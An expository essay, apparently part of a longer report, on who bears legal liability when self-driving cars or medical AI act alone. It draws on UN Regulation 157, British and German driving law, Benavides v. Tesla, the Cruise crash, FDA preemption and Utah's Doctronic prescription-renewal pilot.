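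Suppose the maker set up the clinic's AI as a legal person with $100,000. A patient with $400,000 in losses would recover a quarter of that, and the maker could start again with a new AI. The maker would have less reason to take care, and the patient would have nobody worth blaming and no meaningful apology. Utah, which now lets an AI renew prescriptions, banned legal personhood for AI in 2024.

### Paying first and settling fault later

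Britain chose a simpler solution for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, even if that person was in the driving seat. The victim doesn't have to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever else is liable to the victim, such as the car's maker.

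Under a similar law for clinics, the clinic's insurer would pay the metformin patient once she showed that the AI approved the renewal alone and that the drug injured her. Under the British Act, the maker owes the insurer whatever it would have owed the victim, so the same rule for clinics should keep a liability cap in the clinic's contract with the maker from reducing that amount.

Makers' incentive to take care then depends on whether insurers pursue them. An insurer that has paid a patient $40,000 won't spend $60,000 to prove that the gate was defective, although it might if it had 50 similar claims. If the insurer and the maker settle privately, the patient may never learn what went wrong.

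A no-fault fund goes further by compensating people without deciding who is liable. New Zealand has run one for accidental injuries since 1974. It pays for treatment and up to 80 percent of lost earnings, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation. It covers medical injuries only if a registered health professional gave or directed the treatment. A patient injured by a prescription that an AI renewed might therefore have to argue that the doctor named on the label directed the renewal, even though that doctor never saw it.

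New Zealand deals with blame and apology separately from compensation. Patients can complain to a Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and recommend that a clinic apologise. A fund for AI injuries would need something similar if patients are to get an explanation as well as money.

Researchers disagree about whether no-fault schemes make people careless. Some American states limit lawsuits after car accidents and have each driver's own insurer pay instead. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, linked these laws to more fatal accidents. In a study for the research organisation RAND the same year, David Loughran found no such effect. Careless drivers risk their own safety, but careless AI companies don't, so a fund for AI injuries should probably charge companies with worse safety records more.

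### What insurers will cover

All of these schemes except a public fund need insurers willing to cover AI, and some insurers are moving to exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions could apply to a gate built on a language model but might not apply to one that only calculates a risk score. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in policies that protect executives and professional firms.

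Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, has malpractice insurance for its AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market that covers legal claims when an AI performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent, but probably not a gate that misses three dangerous requests a month if its tests predicted that many.

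The British Act prevents most such exclusions for self-driving cars. An insurer can limit its liability only if the insured person made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. Even then, it can generally refuse payment only to the insured person, and must compensate other victims before recovering the money.

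## Does responsibility move to the maker when a car drives itself?

The main disagreement is over whether a person who hands over control also hands over responsibility. This question is much closer to settled in car law than in medical law, partly because police, insurers and crash victims all need to know who counts as the driver.

### Who is supposed to be driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into levels of automation, three of which matter here. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its set conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

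Level 3 most resembles the prescription clinic, since in both a person stands by until the system alerts them. The levels describe how the maker intends people to use the car, not how well it drives. A company can therefore keep an excellent system at Level 2, and keep the driver responsible, by requiring the driver to watch the road.

### Ten seconds to take over

The main international standard for Level 3 cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which took effect in January 2021. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties, not including the United States. The regulation applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its speed limit was 60 km/h at first and rose to 130 km/h in 2023.

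While the system is on, it must do all the driving and cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When it reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it can stop the car before the event if the driver doesn't respond. It must also ask when something unplanned comes up, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.

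Suppose a car travelling at 95 km/h detects roadworks that aren't on its map while the driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen.

| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car warns the driver and switches off the film, but keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat | 106 m |
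| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car turns on its hazard lights and begins to stop | 264 m |
| About 17 seconds | The car comes to a standstill, if it brakes at the usual maximum for this manoeuvre | 351 m |

The regulation calls the final stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car can start this manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure, and it must brake hard by itself if a crash is imminent. It also uses signs such as eye movements to check that the driver is available. If the driver falls asleep, the car gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand.

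Uber's test car in Tempe alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Under Regulation 157, the driver gets at least ten seconds in an ordinary handover, and the car must handle the situation itself if the driver does nothing. This removes one of the main objections to blaming a supervisor, the lack of time to act. But the ten seconds begin only once the car detects that the driver needs to take over.

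### Britain's immunity for the person in the seat

Regulation 157 governs which cars can be approved and leaves each country to decide whom to prosecute or sue. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car becomes a "user in charge" while the car is driving itself. The user is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.

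The user keeps the duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The user must also stay fit to drive and respond to a transition demand. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, whether or not the user has touched the wheel. Someone who ignores the demand and lets the car stop in a dangerous place could therefore face prosecution.

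Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer. The company must satisfy the government that the car can drive safely and lawfully without anyone watching it. The Act requires the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can order changes, fine the company or suspend its authorisation. If the car speeds, the company does not itself commit the offence, so it is held responsible through regulation rather than the criminal law that applies to a driver.

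The Act creates crimes for companies that hide or falsify safety information, with a more serious offence if someone then dies or is badly hurt. It also restricts who may market a car as self-driving, which would make it harder for a company to suggest that a car drives itself and then, after a crash, say the driver should have been watching.

These protections don't yet apply in Britain because the Act's main provisions aren't in force. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. A separate 2018 law already covers civil claims, and under it the insurer pays first.

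### Germany's driver, keeper and maker

German law divides responsibility among three parties. The keeper, usually the person who owns and runs the car, is strictly liable when its operation injures someone else. This rule long predates automated driving, and the keeper's compulsory insurance normally pays. In 2017 Germany doubled the cap on this liability for crashes caused by automated driving, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident.

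The driver is also liable unless they can show that the crash wasn't their fault. Since 2017 a driver who properly uses a Level 3 system may turn away from the traffic, so looking away no longer counts as fault by itself. But the person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, and must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system signals them to or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended.

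Finally, the victim or the insurer can claim against the maker if the car was defective. The victim can be paid without doing this, which matters when the alleged defect is in software that only the maker understands.

A second German law, from 2021, allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. They have no driver, but each needs a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. The job is similar to that of the clinic's on-call doctor, except that the law specifies the supervisor's duties and requires the keeper's insurance to cover the supervisor too.

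### Few buyers, and vague promises

Hardly anyone has driven a Level 3 car. Honda leased out 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. In January 2026, after weak demand for Drive Pilot, an expensive option, Mercedes confirmed that its revised S-Class would launch without it. BMW reportedly dropped its system from the revised 7 Series. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for designated operators on set roads.

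Both German makers turned instead to better Level 2 systems, which work in more places, cost less, and leave the driver responsible. The makers gave commercial reasons, so the move doesn't prove they were avoiding liability. But a law that moves responsibility to the maker at Level 3 does give makers a reason to stop at Level 2.

Some companies have promised to accept responsibility. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes made a similar statement about Drive Pilot, provided the driver used it properly. A maker is already liable for a defective car, so the promise adds something only if it also covers crashes in which nobody can prove a defect. A buyer would want that coverage written into the contract. The Chinese carmaker BYD made a more concrete promise in 2025, telling customers in China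 that it would pay for damage caused by its automated parking, without a claim on the owner's insurance.

### A Level 2 crash in Key Largo

American law has no general equivalent of the British immunity, so juries divide the blame case by case. The most important verdict so far, *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a Level 2 car, whose driver was never entitled to hand over responsibility.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the dark in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

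The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Pressing the accelerator had overridden part of the cruise control, and the two sides disagreed about which other functions were still active.

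McGee had plenty of warning about his inattention. In three months of owning the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off for the rest of a drive because the driver isn't paying attention. He had found that he could turn it back on by stopping and putting the car in park. On the final drive, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did little to restrict his use of the system.

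The plaintiffs' case was that the maker had designed a system that invited this behaviour. They alleged three main defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manual limited its steering function to highways and other roads with limited access, but the car let McGee switch it on anyway.
- The car monitored drivers badly. It relied on their hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to check where they were looking.
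- The automatic brakes responded only to objects in the car's own lane, so they ignored the Tahoe.

The first theory had the best evidence of a workable alternative. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on the roads it was designed for, and in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers. A plaintiffs' expert also suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three strikeouts, which would have needed no new sensors.

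Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying in a statement that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and was caused by a distracted driver (Fortune, 2025). McGee had admitted that driving safely was his job, that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

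Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admissions did not settle the case. An injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent for a jury to consider whether Tesla was also a cause. On this reasoning, a driver's carelessness doesn't excuse the maker if the car's design made that carelessness more likely.

### How the jury divided it

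On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The awards below come from Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* and from Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

| | The jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
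| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation. The other $86 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The EU's new product directive doesn't let makers subtract another party's share from what they owe.

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. To award them, jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than compensation requires. They had heard about Tesla's marketing, earlier crashes, and how the company handled the data from McGee's car.

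A driver who sues over their own injuries may do far worse. If McGee had been the one injured, he would have recovered nothing from Tesla in most states, despite the defect, because he was 67 percent at fault. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

Unlike moral blame, a jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100, so every point the jury gives the driver reduces what the maker has to pay.

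### Tesla's appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and that punishing makers for drivers' recklessness would discourage safety features. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

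Tesla then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in its support. They argue that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will also brake for hazards that aren't there, and someone may then hit it from behind. This is a fair objection to the third theory of defect, because reducing misses usually increases false alarms. It does little to answer the first theory, because keeping Autopilot off a country road doesn't cause false braking.

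Tesla has a better argument on causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. They thought he would have been less willing to look down with Autopilot off, which seems likely given what he expected the car to do, but nobody can test that.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

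The case also nearly lacked important evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had no such crash data, but an outside expert managed to retrieve it, Electrek reported. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for violations that were "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had argued in a motion that claims of a cover-up were false and had prejudiced the jury. However the appeals court views that argument, a victim who wants to show what a car detected usually depends on the car's maker for the record.

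### The robotaxi that pulled over

A jury cannot assign two-thirds of the fault to a driver when the car has none. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath.

Up to that point, the taxi had done little that a human driver would have avoided. Then its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact instead of blocking the lane, so it drove towards the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again.

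Cruise's engineers had chosen pulling over as the fallback for when something went wrong, much like the minimum risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157. A fallback is safe only if the software has correctly identified the situation. Here, staying still would have been much safer, and a person who felt the car run over something would probably have got out to look.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare, but a company that intends to run thousands of cars can use the estimate to work out roughly how often to expect such a crash.

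| Who acted | What Cruise paid or lost | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 2023 | Its permits to run cars without a driver | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the crash |
| NHTSA, 2024 | $1.5 million | Its crash reports were incomplete |
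| Federal prosecutors, 2024 | $500,000 | It had submitted a false report to influence an investigation |
| The injured woman, by settlement | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Her injuries |

Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million, all for leaving information out of its reports on the crash, so it might have paid none if it had disclosed everything that night. At first, the company told officials about the impact but not the dragging. Only the loss of the permits and the settlement related to the manoeuvre itself.

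No individual was convicted over the Cruise crash. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other senior people, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Two crashes can't establish a rule, but with no driver in the Cruise car, regulators and prosecutors could pursue only the company.

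### A ticket for the company

Minor offences were harder to deal with, because California's traffic law relied on officers handing a ticket to a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn. They could not issue a ticket, so they reported the turn to the company.

Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice doesn't carry an automatic fine, as a human driver's ticket for an illegal turn would, but the DMV can restrict a company's fleet or suspend its permit.

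For software, notices are arguably a more useful penalty than fines. A fine for one U-turn would be trivial to a company like Waymo. A ticket improves one human driver's behavior at best, whereas a regulator can infer from ten notices about the same junction that every car in the fleet may have the same fault.

### When the car never asks

The law is now fairly clear when a takeover works as intended. At least in Germany, and soon in Britain, a person who uses an approved system properly isn't to blame for how it drives, but can be if they ignore the car's request to take over. In both countries the victim can collect from an insurer without having to work out who was at fault.

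Responsibility is less clear when the car should have prompted the driver to take over and didn't. Suppose a Level 3 system isn't approved for heavy rain. A storm begins while the driver is answering email. The software classifies the rain as light and keeps driving, and the car slides into the next lane and injures a motorcyclist.

In Britain, the driver would commit no offence for how the car drove, because the car never issued a transition demand. Regulators could ask whether the company's system still met the standard for authorisation. In Germany, the driver's responsibility would depend on whether the rain was an obvious sign that the system could no longer be used as intended. A prosecutor might argue that anybody would have noticed a storm. The driver could reply that the law allowed them to stop watching the road, and that the car was supposed to judge when the rain was too heavy.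 The German rule gives drivers a reason to look up, but it also leaves them with part of the task that the system was supposed to take over.

The injured motorcyclist gets paid either way, but whether the maker ultimately bears the cost depends on whether the missed request makes the car defective. The new traffic rules don't settle that. A system could match a careful and competent driver over millions of miles and still misjudge this storm. The maker would cite that record, and the insurer would argue that any careful driver would have slowed down.

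There is also less evidence than after an ordinary handover. Regulation 157 requires the car to record when the system was on, when it issued a transition demand, and when the driver took over. Those records can settle whether the driver responded in time. But if the software never detected a reason to issue a transition demand, they show only that the system was on and the car crashed. The insurer would need the sensor data and the maker's test results to find out why.

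The British rule would excuse the on-call doctor in the metformin case. The German exception for obvious circumstances could apply to a driver who hears rain on the roof while answering email, but not to the doctor, who received no sign of a problem.

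## Does a regulator's approval change who answers for a medical AI?

British law will make the company, not the person in the driver's seat, answer for how an approved self-driving car drives. Medical regulators usually decide only whether a company may sell its system, and in most cases their approval doesn't change who pays for harm. But one American approval route blocks most injury claims against the maker, and an agreement in Utah protects the doctor whose name is on an AI's prescriptions.

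### Three systems that clear the easy cases

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI it had allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the software finds more than mild disease, or can't get a usable image, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise the software advises testing again in 12 months, and no doctor has to look at the photographs.

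Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Of the 819 people whose results they could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of them and wrongly cleared the other 25. Digital Diagnostics now sells the test as LumineticsCore, and at least two competing tests are on the market. American doctors have had a billing code for such tests since 2021.

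Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the test's results when a clinic uses it as directed. A patient can therefore claim against an insured company instead of a clinic doctor who never saw the photographs. But this doesn't commit the company to paying for every missed case. About one in eight of the trial's patients with the disease got a negative result, and the FDA authorised the test knowing this. A patient who sues over such a result may still have to show that it fell below a reasonable standard. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as passing on a referral.

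ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal. A radiologist reads all the others. Before a hospital lets ChestLink work alone, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old X-rays, and radiologists then check its reports for a period.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Some National Health Service (NHS) hospitals let it discharge patients from the urgent skin cancer pathway if it rates their lesions as benign. A patient whose cancer it missed would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and the trust could then try to recover any damages it paid from Skin Analytics.

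| System | What it decides alone | What it passes on | Regulatory class | Who answers for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (IDx-DR) | The patient can wait 12 months for the next test | Signs of more than mild disease, and unusable images | Class II in the US | The maker accepts liability for results if the clinic follows the instructions |
| ChestLink | The X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | Class IIb in the EU | Depends on the hospital's contract and national law |
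| DERM | The lesion is benign | Suspicious lesions, and those it can't assess | Class IIa in Britain, class III in the EU | The NHS trust first, which may then claim against the maker |

A miss by any of these systems delays treatment, so the patient has to show that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. The metformin patient can show causation more easily, because the clinic's AI supplied the drug that harmed her.

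### What the doctors' association wants

In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted a policy that makers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept" liability when harm arises directly from a system failure or misdiagnosis. They should insure against this liability and state it in their agreements with users. If an organisation requires doctors to use an AI and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA would hold the organisation liable.

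The AMA represents doctors, whom patients would otherwise sue, so it has an interest in the answer. Its reasoning is still sound. Much like Justice Traynor in the exploding bottle case, it argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. In the metformin case, the maker would therefore answer for the gate's estimate of 1 percent. The policy is less helpful on the clinic's decision to put metformin on the list, because that decision was not a failure of the system. The policy is binding only if a maker agrees to it or a legislature adopts it.

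### What the FDA reviews

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. There are three main routes to market for a device that needs its review.

| Route | What the maker has to show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Most moderate-risk devices, including nearly all AI devices |
| De Novo classification | The device is reasonably safe and effective under set controls, although nothing equivalent exists | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, such as IDx-DR |
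| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective | Most high-risk devices, in class III |

After IDx-DR went through De Novo, rival eye tests could get clearance by showing they were equivalent to it.

Some software needs no review. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that support a health professional's decision. To qualify, a program can't analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it. The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a program merely for offering one recommendation instead of several, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

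All three diagnostic systems analyse images, so none of them qualifies. The metformin clinic's AI also doesn't qualify when it approves a renewal alone, because no professional is there to check its reasoning.

### How full approval can block a lawsuit

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon past the limit on its label and used it in a type of artery the label warned against. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred these claims.

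A 1976 federal statute forbids states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The catheter had premarket approval, which requires the maker to use the design and label that the FDA reviewed. A state jury that decided the design should have been safer would in effect be setting a different requirement.

Ordinary clearance gives a manufacturer less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr's pacemaker had failed, allegedly because of a defective wire, and she too needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, which meant checking whether it was equivalent to older ones, not whether it was safe. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, noting that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a clearance.

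Suppose the FDA gave premarket approval to a prescription gate with a threshold of 2 percent. A patient who argued that the maker should have set it at 1 percent would be asking for a requirement different from the FDA's, so her claim would probably fail. She could still sue if the maker had departed from what the FDA approved, for instance by shipping the gate with a threshold of 20 percent. If the gate had only a 510(k) clearance, she could also argue for the 1 percent threshold. The maker would want to tell the jury about the clearance, but some courts have excluded such evidence because it shows so little about safety.

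The law is less settled for De Novo devices such as IDx-DR. The FDA does examine their safety and attaches special controls, so their makers have a better argument than Medtronic had against Lohr. But the controls for IDx-DR mostly require things like clinical testing and user training, and don't set a threshold that a jury's verdict would contradict.

The bar protects the maker, but a patient can still sue the clinic and the doctor for negligence. Full approval can therefore leave them as the only ones she can sue, which is the opposite of what the AMA wants.

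Justice Antonin Scalia defended the bar on lawsuits by pointing out that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. His point is also fair when applied to the threshold for letting an AI act alone, since a stricter threshold would leave other people waiting for their medicine. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' remedies in a law it passed to protect them. The FDA's review doesn't help patients after they are injured, because the agency doesn't compensate them.

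### Europe's device classes

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a "notified body", often a private company that a government has designated for the job. A device's class also depends on which country's rules apply. DERM is in class III in the EU but class IIa in Britain, which still uses rules based on an older EU directive.

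A European certificate doesn't bar injury claims, whatever the device's class. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from obeying a legal requirement. This defense would rarely help the maker of a gate, because a notified body that accepts the maker's threshold hasn't required the maker to use it.

The certifier may occasionally be liable too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, though they must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a certifier that failed to act.

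### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

In the US, states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials temporarily suspend particular state rules to study a new product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft, and it ran for 12 months. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

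The AI may renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and controlled substances are off the list. A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the request to a doctor.
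3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either approves the renewal or escalates.

It must also escalate if the case is more complex than preset thresholds allow, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement gives no figures for these thresholds. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a doctor.

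Metformin is on the list. Under these rules, the woman in the prescription case might have been asked whether she had gotten her blood test. She could truthfully have said yes, because the hospital had done one three weeks earlier.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the drug list partly by saying that it left out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the office identified kidney values as relevant to metformin. It proposed requiring laboratory results on file for certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, but not for metformin.

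It also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment. It chose instead to have the company recommend these and record why patients declined, because it reasoned that a strict rule could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22 percent of Utah's adults by one estimate. This concern is reasonable, but requiring a test only for patients taking metformin would have affected far fewer people.

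### Three phases of review

The agreement withdraws the doctors gradually.

| Phase | Which renewals it covers | When a doctor reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Originally the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, but every one |
| 3 | All later renewals | Afterwards, with a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to Phase 2, and the office must approve the move. Prescriptions for allergy drugs, for example, no longer count toward the 250 for blood thinners. A review of 250 prescriptions can still miss a rare error.

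Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described Phase 2 as a check on only 10 percent of cases. The signed agreement is stricter: in Phase 2, a doctor should see a bad metformin renewal soon after it goes out, perhaps before the drug has built up. In Phase 3, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no doctor looks at it in that month's sample.

### Whom the agreement protects

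Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to their agreement. But the agreement states twice that it does not affect the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, so an injured patient can still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

The doctor named on the prescription gets a separate protection. The division won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who hasn't dealt directly with the patient or another health professional. If that condition applies to each renewal, the protection covers a doctor who never looks at the requests but not one who phones a patient about a worrying request.

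This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". The standards may still exist, but the division has agreed not to enforce them when the AI acts alone. The protection doesn't cover lawsuits, so a patient could still sue the named doctor. She would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and the doctor would argue that there was no such duty because they had never met.

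The state has also protected itself by requiring Doctronic to cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* adds that the state isn't responsible for what a participant does, and that admission to the sandbox isn't approval of a product. So the officials who allowed the AI to be tried on patients don't answer to those patients in court, though they can end the agreement at any time.

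I think protecting the named doctor would be fair if the company had an equally clear duty to pay, since the doctor never made the decision. But the agreement excuses the doctor without putting anyone else's licence at risk, because Doctronic doesn't have one.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarised. All of them come from Phase 1, when a doctor reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent, and the doctor judged 69 percent of those escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

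| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6.5 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalated | Found it too cautious | 8.7 |

The second row is the closest the pilot comes to counting misses, but a doctor's request for another laboratory result doesn't show that the renewal was harmful. Doctronic sent these cases to a second doctor, and Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases. This figure is slightly biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion on the disagreements alone can raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. Nobody reported asking a second doctor about the renewals that the first had accepted.

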